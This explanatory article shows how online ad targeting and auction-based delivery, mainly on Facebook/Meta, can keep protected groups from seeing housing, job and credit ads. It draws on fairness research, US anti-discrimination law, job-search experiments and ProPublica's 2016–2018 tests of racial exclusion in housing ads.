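# How Targeted Advertising Can Exclude Groups from Housing, Jobs and Credit: The Argument, the Cases and the Law

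## How an online ad reaches one person and not another

Targeted advertising shows an ad to some people and not others based on data about them, such as their age, where they live, and what they have read or clicked. Unlike a newspaper, which prints the same job notice for every reader, a social network chooses ads for each person separately, so two colleagues may have no ads in common, and neither can easily tell what the other saw. This matters little for most products, but it matters more for homes, jobs and loans because the United States and many other countries forbid discrimination in offering them, and a person who never hears of a vacancy is unlikely to apply.

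Since about 2016, civil rights groups, journalists and researchers have worried that online ad systems keep some protected groups from hearing about housing, jobs and credit. A protected group is made up of people who share a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which the law forbids discrimination. Most of the evidence concerns the social network Facebook. Its owner, Facebook, Inc., renamed itself Meta Platforms in October 2021 and also runs Instagram.

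The advertiser first chooses who may see an ad (targeting), and the platform then chooses which of those people see it (delivery). *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) treats targeting and delivery as separate places where discrimination can enter.

### Targeting: the advertiser's part

Suppose a freight company in Columbus, Ohio, wants to hire dispatchers and buys an ad on Facebook. In an online form, it picks an objective, such as visits to its website. It uploads a picture and text, sets a budget, and describes the people it wants to reach.

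An advertiser can choose its audience in several ways. It can select people by age, gender, place, interests and behavior. In 2019, Ali and colleagues reported over 1,000 ready-made attributes and hundreds of thousands of free-form ones. The advertiser can also upload the names and addresses of people it already knows, or ask for a "lookalike audience" of people the platform selects because they resemble those on a list the advertiser supplies.

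The freight company cannot use most of these targeting options. Since December 2019, anyone advertising a home, a job or credit in the United States has had to tell the platform so, and the platform then restricts the options available. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a guide for developers updated in May 2026, sets out the limits. The age range is generally 18 to 65 and over, and the audience must include all genders. Advertisers cannot target by ZIP code, and any location must include at least a 15-mile radius around the chosen point. Interests must come from an approved list.

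The ban on ZIP codes addresses proxies, which are traits that the law does not protect but that go along with ones it does. Many American cities are still so segregated by race that choosing ZIP codes can amount to choosing a race. Lookalike audiences raise a similar problem, since people who resemble a mostly white customer list may be mostly white too. For housing, job and credit ads, Facebook offered a substitute, the Special Ad Audience, which ignored age, gender and ZIP code when matching people to a customer list. It later withdrew the tool, and Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) attributes the decision to concern that advertisers might use it to get around the rules.

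So the freight company has a broad eligible audience, meaning everyone the targeting allows. Suppose it includes 300,000 adults in and around Columbus. A budget of a few hundred dollars will not put the ad in front of all of them, so the platform chooses who sees it.

The optimization goal on the form affects that choice by setting which result the platform pursues. Meta's *Bidding overview*, another developer guide, gives the example of an app ad, which goes to people who are more likely to install the app when the goal is installs. For an ad meant to draw clicks on a link, the default goal is clicks, but the advertiser can choose impressions or reach instead. If the freight company keeps the default, the platform will look for people who are likely to click, and they are not necessarily the people who would make good dispatchers.

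### Delivery: an auction for every slot

Each time a person scrolls toward a spot reserved for an ad, the platform holds an auction for that one spot. Its software gathers the ads whose audiences include this person, scores each of them, and displays the one with the highest score. Meta's name for the score is total value. The company's 2023 paper describes the arithmetic in words, and Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, write it as an equation:

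total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the action it wants, here a click. The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that this person will take that action. Ad quality is a score for the ad itself, based on factors such as how many viewers hid it and whether its wording looks sensational. A high bid can therefore lose to a lower one if the platform predicts that the person is much more likely to respond to the lower bidder's ad.

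Meta's machine learning controls all three parts, including the bid, as Imana and colleagues point out. Advertisers generally set a budget, and the platform bids for them person by person without reporting the individual bids. An advertiser can cap the bid, at $3 for instance, but Meta can still bid less. The platform also applies pacing, which Meta's *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) describes as a multiplier on an ad's total value. Pacing ordinarily keeps a campaign from spending its whole budget in the first few days.

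The formula has kept the same basic form since 2019, but what its terms cover has changed. In 2019, according to Ali and colleagues, Facebook's "estimated action rates" measured how an ad did with users in general, and the individual's likely interest counted under quality and relevance. By 2023 the action rate was specific to the individual. The June 2026 version of Meta's bidding guide describes an "effective bid" that the platform calculates from the advertiser's bid, its bidding strategy and the probability of the result. That description leaves out quality, but the guide covers only bidding, so this is weak evidence that Meta has dropped the quality score. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include Meta researchers, still included an assessment of quality in the auction.

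The systems that make these predictions have changed a great deal. In late 2025 Meta launched a new ranking model on Instagram that can have about a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The model uses long records of a person's past behavior and still produces a result in roughly a tenth of a second. Meta (2026) credits it with a 3% rise in conversions (purchases, sign-ups and the like) and a 5% rise in the click-through rate among the users it served.

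Outsiders thus know the formula but very little about the numbers that go into it. Meta's *Our approach to explaining ranking* links to plain-language explanations of the systems behind Facebook's Feed, Marketplace and dating service, but has none for ads.

### One job ad, two people

The freight company bids $20 a click for its ad, and this example leaves quality out of the calculation. Alex and Robin both live in Columbus, belong to the eligible audience, and are scrolling through Facebook at lunchtime. For each of them, the strongest rival ad has a total value of $0.20.

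The platform's model estimates that Alex has a 1.2% chance of clicking on the job ad. The ad's total value is $20 × 0.012, or $0.24, which beats the rival ad's $0.20, so Alex sees the job ad. The model estimates a 0.8% chance for Robin. That makes the job ad worth $20 × 0.008, or $0.16, so Robin sees the rival ad. The job ad wins when the estimated chance of a click is above 1%, because $0.20 ÷ $20 = 0.01.

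The predictions for Alex and Robin differ by only four clicks in a thousand, but Alex sees the job ad and Robin does not, because each auction fills a single slot and only the winning ad is shown. Robin may still be interested in the job. If the model is right, twelve in a thousand people like Alex would click on the ad, and eight in a thousand people like Robin would. When the auctions for all thousand people like Robin go the same way, those eight miss the ad along with the other 992.

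Competing bids also affect who sees an ad. Suppose that Sam has the same 1.2% chance of clicking as Alex, but a cosmetics company values customers like Sam highly, and its ad has a total value of $0.30 in Sam's auction. The job ad's total value is still $0.24, so it loses. Ali and colleagues call this a market effect. An advertiser with a small budget tends to lose the auctions for people whom other advertisers value highly, even if it has no view about those people. Pacing can also change the result. If the multiplier cuts the job ad's total value by a fifth to save budget, the value falls to $0.192 for Alex, who then doesn't see the ad either.

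This example is simplified. Ads compete to be shown to Robin in many auctions a week, and the job ad may win one when competition is weak, so losing a single auction doesn't exclude Robin. But if the platform predicts that Robin is unlikely to respond to the ad, that prediction will probably lower the ad's chances in later auctions too.

Such a difference in prediction can come from what people do on the platform. For housing, job and credit ads in the United States and Canada, Meta reports that it has worked to remove inputs that state a protected characteristic, such as the gender on a user's profile, or whose names suggest one. Meta's paper acknowledges that a person's interests and activity can still affect which ads they see. It gives the example of women who have had fewer role models in physics, who may show less interest in physics careers and may then see ads for those careers less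 often. In 2023 Meta also added a correction to the bids on housing ads, which it later extended to job and credit ads. The calculations above do not include this correction.

### How much sorting goes on

Ad delivery routinely sorts people, and the best large-scale measurement of this comes from Meta's own data. Burtch and colleagues examined 181,890 A/B tests that advertisers ran in the spring of 2025. In an A/B test, the platform randomly divides users into two groups, one eligible for version A of a campaign and the other for version B. The random split makes the groups alike, but the ordinary auction then determines who in each group sees the ad, so the people who saw A may not resemble the people who saw B.

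The two audiences in a test often differed. The researchers compared them on gender, age band, type of phone, language and several other traits, and on the 72 numbers Meta's ranking models use to summarize a user. In 22% of the comparisons, the audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. As a check, the researchers looked at 3,204 tests of another type, in which both groups pass through the same delivery process and the platform withholds the ad from one of them at the last moment. Only 0.16% of comparisons in those tests crossed the threshold.

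The 22% does not measure the effect of prediction alone, because versions A and B often differed in budget, targeting or placement as well as in wording and pictures. The imbalance shrank as the researchers restricted the sample to tests with matching settings. They found no imbalance in the strictest sample, which had only three tests, or in 17 further tests with the same settings. The study is also not about discrimination. It does not name race among the traits it compares, and it does not analyze job ads separately. Four of the five authors work for Meta, one of them part-time, and they regard the sorting as intended because it lets advertisers preview how a campaign will perform in practice. Still, the study leaves little doubt that the platform normally sends different campaigns to different kinds of people. The direct evidence on jobs and housing comes from Ali and colleagues, who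 showed in 2019 that real ads with neutral targeting can reach audiences heavily skewed by race and sex.

### Counting who saw an ad

An ad's actual audience is the people who saw it. Impressions are the number of times the ad was shown, while reach is the number of different people who saw it at least once.

An ad's audience can look balanced or skewed depending on whether we count people reached or impressions. Suppose the freight company's ad reaches 100 women and 100 men, and each woman sees it three times and each man once. Women are then half of the people reached but account for 300 of the 400 impressions, or 75%. The campaign leans heavily toward women by impressions, although the repeat views did not reach any additional women.

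Skew is the difference between the make-up of the audience that sees an ad and the make-up of a stated comparison audience. A skew figure means little without the comparison audience, because changing that audience can change the size and direction of the skew. If women are 50% of the eligible audience and 40% of the actual audience, the ad is skewed against women by ten percentage points. If the comparison audience is instead experienced dispatchers in Ohio, and 30% of them are women, the same ad is skewed toward women by ten points.

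### What the law forbids

In the United States, four federal statutes cover most of the ads at issue:

- The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers the sale, rental and financing of homes, including the advertising of them, and forbids discrimination by race, color, religion, sex, disability, national origin or the presence of children in a family.
- Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employers with at least 15 employees, as well as employment agencies and unions, and forbids discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin.
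- The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 protects workers and applicants aged 40 or over.
- The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers lending, and forbids discrimination by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance or has exercised certain consumer credit rights.

The protected characteristics depend on what the ad offers. Age is protected for job and loan ads, for instance, but the Fair Housing Act does not list it. State laws add many more characteristics. The list Meta compiled from major federal and state laws includes smoking, firearm ownership and membership in a local commission.

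Lawyers distinguish two ways of breaking such laws. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, as the freight company clearly would if it asked a platform to show its ad only to men. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral has a worse effect on a protected group, without justification. For example, the company could show its ad only to people who had played on a high school football team, which would exclude almost all women. This would be disparate impact if the company could not show that football has anything to do with dispatching trucks. European law makes a closely similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination.

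A disparate treatment claim generally requires proof that the protected characteristic was a reason for the decision, while a disparate impact claim does not. Disparate impact is therefore the more natural fit for an auction in which nobody mentions sex or race, though how far American law should judge a practice by its effects is disputed. Under either theory, a claimant must identify a decision, rule or practice to challenge. In Robin's lost auction, the claimant could point to a prediction of 0.8% and a rival ad worth four cents more.

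## The argument that harmless decisions add up to exclusion

Missing one job ad because a rival ad was worth four cents more does Robin no harm that anyone would notice. The argument that such misses matter anyway rests on four claims:

1. One unseen ad costs a person almost nothing.
2. The misses fall more often on some groups than on others, so they do not cancel out.
3. Many advertisers use the same few platforms, so the same skew repeats from one advertiser to the next.
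4. People lack other good ways to hear of the opportunity.

If all four claims hold, a group can fail to hear about many of the available jobs, homes or loans, even though no single decision appreciably harmed any of its members. The evidence is weakest for the claim that people lack other ways to hear about these opportunities.

### What one unseen ad costs

Robin had a 0.8% chance of clicking on the dispatcher ad. If one in twenty people who click on the ad then apply, and the freight company hires one in twenty applicants, missing the ad reduced Robin's chance of getting the job by 1 in 50,000 (0.008 × 0.05 × 0.05). If the job would be worth $10,000 more to Robin than the alternative, the average loss is 20 cents. The application and hiring rates are only illustrative, but they would have to be much higher to make the loss large.

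Across 100,000 people in Robin's position, though, two would on average have got a job. Nobody could ever find out which two.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known discussion of acts like this. In Parfit's example, a thousand torturers each press a button that slightly raises the current running through each of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference that any one press makes, but together the presses cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong, because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people and the person acting knows that enough others are doing the same. An advertiser sees the results of its own campaign and little of anyone else's, so the knowledge condition makes it hard to blame the freight company for a pattern across thousands of campaigns. The platform runs every auction, so it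 is in a much better position to know about the pattern.

Shelly Kagan replied in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that harmless acts cannot add up to harm in this way. If a thousand presses take a victim from comfort to agony, then at some press the victim must begin to report feeling worse. At least one press therefore makes a difference, and every torturer risks making that press. Philosophers still dispute this argument about pain, but it describes ads well. Missing a job ad nearly always makes no difference to a person, but very occasionally it means losing the whole job. The expected number of jobs lost across a population is the number of missed ads multiplied by the average chance that missing one loses someone a job. How far the losses add up for one person depends on whether that person keeps missing out.

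### Why the misses may not cancel

If chance alone decided who saw which ad, people who missed one would see another, and most would see about the same number over a year. Ali and colleagues showed that chance is not the only factor, since real job and housing ads with neutral targeting reached skewed audiences. But skews in opposite directions can offset each other. The Intercept (2021) reported that a University of Southern California team advertised similar jobs at companies with mostly male and mostly female workforces, and Facebook showed the mostly male companies' ads to more men and the mostly female companies' ads to more women. A woman in that experiment could see as many job ads as a man, but for different employers, which matters if those employers pay differently.

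Missed ads add up against a group only if something disadvantages that group across many ads. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) showed mathematically in *Fairness Under Composition* that competition from other advertisers can do this even when no advertiser does anything wrong. They start from a standard called individual fairness, which says that two people's chances of getting something may differ by no more than the people themselves differ in the respects that matter for it. Two equally qualified people must therefore have the same chance of seeing a job ad.

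Their example has one ad slot and two bidders, an employer and a seller of household goods. Suppose that Ana and Ben are equally qualified, and the employer bids for each of them half the time, as individual fairness requires. The seller bids for Ana 60% of the time and for Ben 20% of the time, because Ana buys more household goods. That is fair too, since interest in household goods is what matters for the seller's ad. If the seller wins whenever both bid, then:

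chance of seeing the job ad = (1 − chance that the seller bids) × chance that the employer bids

Ana's chance of seeing the job ad is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, and Ben's is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Ben is twice as likely as Ana to see it, although their qualifications are identical.

Dwork and Ilvento proved that the problem in this example is general. For almost any two kinds of ad, and any method of choosing a winner when both advertisers bid, there are bidding rules that are fair when each advertiser acts alone and unfair when the two compete. The theorem guarantees only that such rules exist, and Ana and Ben would still have equal chances if the seller happened to want them equally. To get a sense of how often unfairness arises, Dwork and Ilvento simulated groups of 100 students, each of whom could be invited to a pizza lunch or to a seminar at the same hour, but not both. When a coin toss settled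 the conflicts, about one pair of students in five had chances of a pizza invitation that differed by more than their suitability justified. The excess was usually small, averaging three percentage points.

An employer who tries to fix the problem can make it harder to see. Suppose that 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women are online, and that 30 of the women are new mothers, whom sellers of household goods bid more to reach. The job ad reaches 50 of the men, 35 of the 70 other women, and none of the new mothers. The employer notices that it is reaching too few women and raises its bids for them. The ad now reaches 50 men and 50 women, but the new mothers still don't see it, because the sellers of household goods still outbid the employer. The employer probably can't check for this, because it is unlikely to have data on who is a parent, and the law in some places may forbid it to collect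 any.

Dwork and Ilvento also propose a remedy. The platform first draws at random which kind of ad will get the slot, then checks whether that advertiser wants to reach this person. Ana and Ben then have the same chance of seeing the job ad, but some slots stay empty because the advertiser drawn did not want the person, which costs the platform revenue.

### Working the sum

Suppose that 40 relevant job ads run in a year. Members of one group have a 5% chance of seeing each, and members of another have a 2% chance. If each ad is a fresh and independent draw, the chance of seeing at least one is:

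1 − (1 − chance of seeing each ad)^(number of ads)

This gives 87% for the first group and 55% for the second. A difference of three percentage points on each ad becomes a difference of 32 points over the year. The table shows how the result changes with the number of ads.

| Relevant ads | Sees at least one, at 5% each | Sees at least one, at 2% each | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 2.0% | 3 |
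| 10 | 40.1% | 18.3% | 22 |
| 30 | 78.5% | 45.5% | 33 |
| 40 | 87.1% | 55.4% | 32 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 86.7% | 13 |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 98.2% | 2 |

The gap is slight when there are only one or two ads, widest at about 30, and nearly closed by 200. Measured this way, small misses exclude people most when opportunities are moderately scarce.

Dwork and Ilvento use the same formula for college admissions, where they ask whether a student gets into at least one college. As with ads, colleges that are each fair can be unfair in combination, but with enough colleges any two students' chances converge. Counting whether a student gets in anywhere makes sense for admissions, because one place is usually enough. Seeing one ad is worth much less than winning a place. Most people need several applications to get a job, so the number of ads they see matters as well as whether they see any. When 200 ads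 run, people in the first group see ten on average and people in the second see four, and the ratio stays at 2.5 to 1 however many ads run.

The bottom row looks reassuring mostly because of the independence assumption. Suppose instead that 40% of the group have the same 5% chance of seeing each ad as people outside the group, and the platform never shows these ads to the other 60%. The group's average chance of seeing any single ad is still 2%. But after 40 ads only 35% of the group have seen at least one, and by 200 ads the share has levelled off at 40%. The gap between the groups is then 60 points, and further ads do not narrow it.

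An auditor who measures the audience of one ad at a time cannot distinguish these two cases, because the rates are 5% and 2% for every ad in both. Telling them apart would take a record of which ads each person saw over months, which the platform holds. The actual pattern is probably somewhere between the two. The platform bases its predictions on a person's past behavior, which changes slowly, so someone who misses one dispatcher ad is more likely than average to miss the next. But few people are so unappealing to every advertiser that none of the ads ever wins an auction to reach them.

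### Many advertisers, one platform

Whether the skew repeats from advertiser to advertiser depends partly on how much the advertisers share. Philosophers and computer scientists have debated a similar question under the name "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice of planting a single crop. Most of that debate is about hiring software. A standard example is Kyle Behm, who was rejected by one employer after another and then learned that they all used the same screening test.

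Creel and Hellman make a general argument from cases like this in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). They hold that a single employer does not wrong an applicant by rejecting them for an arbitrary reason, meaning one that doesn't serve the employer's own aims, because employers owe applicants no general duty to pursue those aims efficiently. But when one algorithm, or several trained on the same data, makes the decisions across a whole sector, the applicant is shut out of all of it. They think exclusion on this scale needs a justification, even if the algorithm passes the usual tests of fairness between groups.

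*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) describes a different harm, in which firms that share a ranking hire worse people. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, and each can rank the candidates by its own judgment or use a more accurate shared ranking. Under two fairly mild conditions, the shared ranking can have a level of accuracy at which each firm does better by using it whatever the other does, yet the two people hired are worse on average than if both firms had used their own judgment. This happens because a second, independent ranking catches some good candidates that the first missed, and the firms lose that benefit when they share one. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention applicants who are rejected everywhere as a common and significant concern, but they do not model that harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*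 (2026) puts a limit on the total loss in a related model of a hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare.

The main reply to Creel and Hellman is *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper.) Hedden and Raghavan point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. If two firms each hire one of three candidates in turn, a shared ranking has six possible orders, and a given candidate comes last and misses out in two of them. With separate rankings there are 36 combinations, and that candidate misses out in 12, so the chance is one in three either way. Even with a shared ranking, a candidate rejected by the first firm can be hired by the second, because the first firm's hire leaves the pool and the runner-up moves to the top.

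That last point fails for ads, because a person who sees one job ad can still be shown the next. Forty ads that each reach 5% of people could together reach everyone, or they could reach the same 5% forty times. So a shared delivery system can change how many people hear of any job at all, even though it can't change how many jobs there are. Hedden and Raghavan do establish that the final loss is largely a transfer. If fewer women hear of a vacancy, somebody else probably fills it.

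Under discrimination law, it matters who is excluded, and on this question Hedden and Raghavan's conclusion is more guarded. In some of their models, a shared algorithm makes it more likely that a whole social group goes without jobs. In others, it makes this less likely or makes no difference. The finding of no difference assumes that nobody knows anything about which groups the algorithms disfavor. That assumption doesn't hold for ad delivery, where researchers have measured skews by race and sex. But those skews are much milder than the extreme case in which Hedden and Raghavan find sharing clearly worse, where every available algorithm ranks all the members of some group at the bottom.

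Platforms also differ from hiring software in what carries over from one advertiser to another. A hiring test may give an applicant one score that every employer sees. Meta's system scores the fit between one person and one ad, so ads for dispatching jobs could lose every auction to reach Robin while ads for nursing jobs win many. A low score therefore tends to recur mainly for similar ads. Competing bids affect a wider range of ads, because if cosmetics companies bid a lot for Sam's attention, Sam becomes harder to reach for mortgage lenders and for employers hiring dispatchers or nurses.

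Hedden and Raghavan find another objection to monoculture stronger: a single algorithm tends to favor options it already has data on and learns little about the rest. A platform that rarely shows dispatcher ads to women will collect few of their clicks, so it will be slow to correct an estimate of their interest that is too low. They also see an advantage in sharing an algorithm, because outcomes that depend on one algorithm are easier to trace and correct. If Meta's delivery system causes a skew, one change at Meta can reduce it for thousands of advertisers who don't know about it.

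### Other ways to hear of a job

Hedden and Raghavan argue that getting a résumé in front of a recruiter often does little for someone who doesn't get the job. Seeing an ad also often does little for someone who doesn't get the job, home or loan it advertises. Missing an ad matters only if the person would not have found the opportunity some other way, and at least one American court has considered it relevant that the information was available elsewhere.

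Most people have other ways to find work. Carrillo-Tudela, Kaas and Lochner (2023), in *Matching through Search Channels*, studied how German firms and workers find each other. In the household survey they used, 88% of workers looked at job postings, but postings of every kind led to only 24% of successful searches, against 31% for personal contacts and 16% for the public employment agency. Workers used 2.3 channels on average. Better-paid workers were more likely to find jobs through postings, and lower-paid workers through contacts or the agency. Ads in social feeds are one type of posting, so they can account for only part of that 24%. But contacts are a poor substitute for ads when a worker knows nobody in the trade, and this will often be true of workers from a group that is rare in an occupation.

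In the United States, a growing share of jobs goes to people who were not looking for one. *Hunting for talent* reports that the share of workers hired through recruiting rose from 4.9% in 1991 to 14.3% in 2022, in a nationally representative survey of 10,000 people. The share is higher among skilled workers and people with LinkedIn profiles. Someone whom no recruiter contacts can't make up for it by searching harder, because firms choose whom to approach.

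Searching also requires knowing what to search for. Quaresmini, Schiaffonati and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Distributive Justice* that ads spread concepts as well as offers, and that delivery can harm people even when every group gets an equal share. They build on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of hermeneutical injustice, the disadvantage of lacking the concepts to make sense of one's own experience. Such harm can arise when relevant ads never reach a group. If campaigns about Alzheimer's disease target older people, for example, a younger person with early symptoms may be unable to connect them with available care. It can also arise when a group sees so many simplified or sensational ads that it forms a distorted idea of the subject.

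They propose that among people who would understand an ad, the same share of each group should see it. For jobs, the worry would be that someone who never sees an ad for dispatchers never thinks of dispatching as possible work. Their evidence is only indirectly related to that worry. It consists of simulations and surveys about AIDS advertising from 1986 and 1987. Heterosexual respondents reported seeing less of the campaign than homosexual respondents did, and greater exposure was not consistently associated with greater change in behavior. They stress that these are correlations.

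### What happens when people see more vacancies

*How can AI improve search and matching?* (Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot, 2023) reports the best test of how much exposure matters, a trial on Sweden's largest online job board, which the public employment service runs. The researchers added personal recommendations of vacancies that people with similar clicking histories had viewed. They randomly chose which of 1.9 million users saw recommendations and which of 605,000 vacancies could appear in them. The other users saw the ordinary site and could still find every vacancy by searching, so the trial isolates what people lose by not being shown something that is freely available.

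Recommended vacancies got 44% more clicks from the users who saw the lists. Those users clicked slightly less on everything else, so their total clicks rose by only 0.4%. Over the following six months, their employment rate was 0.65% higher. If 600 in every 1,000 of them would have had jobs anyway, that means about four more people with jobs per 1,000. The effect on where people worked was larger, as recommending a vacancy made a person 10% more likely to end up at that workplace. A seemingly newer summary by Le Barbanchon and colleagues gives 5% for this effect and 0.6% for the employment effect.

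Firms whose vacancies the site recommended more often did not hire significantly more people, which fits Hedden and Raghavan's point that changing who hears of a job mostly changes who gets it. The effect on where people worked was twice as large for young, less educated and unemployed people as for others, so the people with the fewest alternatives had the most to lose from not seeing the lists.

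Two French experiments also found small effects or none. *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search* (Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with about 800,000 job seekers and 40,000 establishments. The researchers steered job seekers toward firms that were likely to recruit and found a 1% rise in the rate of finding short-term jobs. *Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down?* describes a trial with 212,277 people in which researchers encouraged some of them to use a job-search site with tips and recommendations. They found no effect on any employment outcome over 18 months.

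More active help has done better in some places, which suggests that hearing of a vacancy is often not the main obstacle. Field, Garlick and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't Jobseekers Search More?*, changed the default way of starting an application on a job platform in Pakistan, and applications rose by 600%. The extra applications were about as successful as ordinary ones, so people had been passing up good vacancies on a platform they already used. Wheeler, Garlick and colleagues (2021), in *LinkedIn(to) Job Opportunities*, trained job seekers to use LinkedIn and raised their employment rate by seven percentage points for at least a year. They attribute the effect to better information about employers and perhaps to referrals. Neither trial tested ads, but both show that job seekers with internet access can still miss available openings.

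None of these experiments withheld a paid ad in a social feed. Unlike visitors to a Swedish job board, most people scrolling through Facebook are not looking for work. They may be less likely to act on a job ad, but also less likely to hear of the job any other way, so the Swedish figure could be too high or too low for them.

The trials also concern only jobs, and their numbers do not apply to housing or credit. A landlord rents an apartment to one applicant, sometimes within days, so hearing about it late can be as bad as never hearing about it. Most lenders take applications all year, so a missed loan ad is easier to replace, and missing an ad for an expensive loan may even leave a person better off.

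Researchers could in principle test the argument directly by withholding job or housing ads from randomly chosen people for a year, then comparing where those people work and live with where others do. Meta already withholds ads from random groups of users in some of its tests, though a company might hesitate to keep vacancies from people on purpose.

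## Housing ads that excluded people by race, 2016 to 2019

Advertisers can also exclude people on purpose, unlike in the earlier examples, where nobody meant to keep Robin or Ana from seeing a job ad. If a landlord tells the platform not to show an ad to some group, the ad never enters the auctions for those people, so they won't see it whatever the bid. Between 2016 and 2019, journalists, civil rights groups and researchers showed that Facebook let housing advertisers do this, at first by choosing from a menu and later through less obvious methods.

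### The ad that ProPublica bought

In October 2016, reporters at ProPublica, an American nonprofit newsroom, bought an ad through Facebook's online form. They aimed it at people who were house hunting and used the form's menu to exclude anyone with an African American, Asian American or Hispanic "ethnic affinity". Facebook approved the ad 15 minutes later. ProPublica's *Facebook Lets Advertisers Exclude Users by Race* likened this to a newspaper offering to put an ad only in the copies that went to white readers. ProPublica later clarified that the ad was not for a home, though it had run in Facebook's housing categories. The test therefore showed that advertisers could use the menu to exclude these groups, but not that Facebook would approve the same exclusions on an ad for an apartment.

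Facebook argued that affinity is not race, because it did not ask members their race but assigned them an affinity based on the pages and posts they had liked or engaged with. As an example of a harmless use, it described a company running one campaign in Spanish and another in English that excludes the Hispanic group, to see which does better. Facebook's policies already prohibited advertisers from using the options to discriminate.

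The first part of this defense depends on how closely affinity followed race. Speicher, Ali and colleagues (2018) measured this in *Potential for Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising*. They used North Carolina's public voter records, which state each voter's race, to upload random lists of 10,000 voters of a single race to Facebook's ad tool. The tool estimated that, among the people it could match, 82.5% of Black voters, 50.8% of Hispanic voters and 28.8% of Asian voters had the corresponding affinity. Excluding the African American group would therefore have removed most Black users, while excluding the Asian American group would have missed most Asian users.

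### Promises and a retest

In November 2016, Facebook vice president Erin Egan promised in *Improving Enforcement and Promoting Diversity* that the company would build tools to detect ads for housing, jobs and credit and disable ethnic affinity targeting for them. In a February 2017 follow-up post with the same main title, Facebook said it would reject any such ad that included or excluded one of the affinity groups. If the ad used any other audience category, the advertiser would have to certify that it was obeying the law. Both measures depended on software recognizing that an ad was for housing, a job or credit.

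In November 2017 ProPublica tested the new system with dozens of ads for rental housing that did not exist. The excluded groups included African Americans, Jews, Spanish speakers, mothers of high school students, and people interested in wheelchair ramps. Facebook approved every ad within three minutes, except one that excluded people interested in Islam, which it approved after 22 minutes. Facebook should have rejected the ads that used racial categories and asked for certification on the others, but it did neither. It had also renamed the category "multicultural affinity" and moved it from the "Demographics" section of the menu to "Behaviors".

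ProPublica targeted one of the ads by ZIP code, without using any personal trait. It chose the Brooklyn ZIP codes where more than half of the residents were non-Hispanic white, and Facebook's form displayed a message praising the choice of audience.

ProPublica deleted each ad as soon as Facebook approved it, so the retest shows what Facebook would accept but not how many landlords were excluding people this way. That number is hard to determine. A newspaper reader can report a rental ad that says "no kids", but people excluded from a targeted ad's audience don't see the ad and so don't know to complain.

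Facebook admitted an enforcement failure, blamed it on a technical fault, and said that its system had flagged millions of other ads. In the *Statement from Rob Goldman, Vice President, Ad Products* (2017), it added that its safeguards should have been more thorough. From December 1, 2017, Facebook stopped all advertisers, whatever they were selling, from excluding the affinity groups, and in *Removed Exclusion Targeting of Multicultural Affinity Segments for Ads* (2017) it extended the ban to other sensitive categories. By then, the federal housing department had closed an inquiry it opened after the first article.

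In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organization, and three local groups sued Facebook. Using ProPublica's method, they had set up fake housing companies and bought ads over several months. ProPublica (2018) reported that Facebook now blocked exclusion by race, but that the groups had still managed to exclude "soccer moms", parents of teenagers, and people interested in disabled parking permits or the Spanish-language television network Telemundo. When ProPublica tried some of these categories itself, it mostly got the certification screen, though it too was able to exclude people interested in Telemundo.

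In a separate California case, Facebook argued that advertisers alone were responsible for their targeting. It relied on Section 230, a 1996 law that shields online platforms from liability for content that other people supply.

### Why removing the menu items was not enough

Targeting by interest in Telemundo worked because an interest can be a proxy for ethnicity. Speicher and colleagues studied how many ways there were to target people by proxy, and argued that regulators should judge an ad by the people its targeting selects, not by the names of the options the advertiser used. Their measure divides the share of a group that the targeting includes by the share of everyone else that it includes. A ratio of 1 means that the targeting includes both at the same rate. They suggest 1.25 as a possible threshold for calling an audience discriminatory, whether the group is over- or under-represented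 by that factor. This threshold mirrors a rule of thumb used in American employment law.

Take the interest category for BlackNews.com, a news site. Among American Facebook users with this interest, 89% had an African American affinity, against 16% of all American users. The ratio is therefore:

(0.89 ÷ 0.16) ÷ (0.11 ÷ 0.84) ≈ 42

A person with the affinity was about 42 times as likely to be in that audience as a person without it.

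Advertisers can use a category like this to reach Black users, but excluding it doesn't keep out most Black users, who have never shown an interest in that site. A landlord who wanted to avoid Black tenants could exclude more of them by showing the ad only to people with a trait that is more common among white users. In the North Carolina sample, Facebook labeled about 14% of people "very conservative", and white voters were 5.2 times as likely as others to have the label. An ad shown only to that group would miss most white people too, but a landlord with one apartment to rent doesn't need to reach them all.

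Facebook's software also helped advertisers find proxies by suggesting interests related to any they typed in. Speicher and colleagues started from "Fox", whose audience was 37% conservative, and after following six suggestions reached a radio show whose audience was 95% conservative. Facebook offered hundreds of thousands of free-form interests, so no list of banned words could have covered them all.

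Advertisers could also target people by race without using categories. Eight states published voter records that included race, so anyone could pick out the voters of one race and upload their names, addresses and phone numbers to Facebook. Facebook matched about 6,300 of the 10,000 Black voters on one such list to accounts that ads could reach. The uploaded list did not include race, so Facebook would have had trouble noticing that the voters had been chosen by race.

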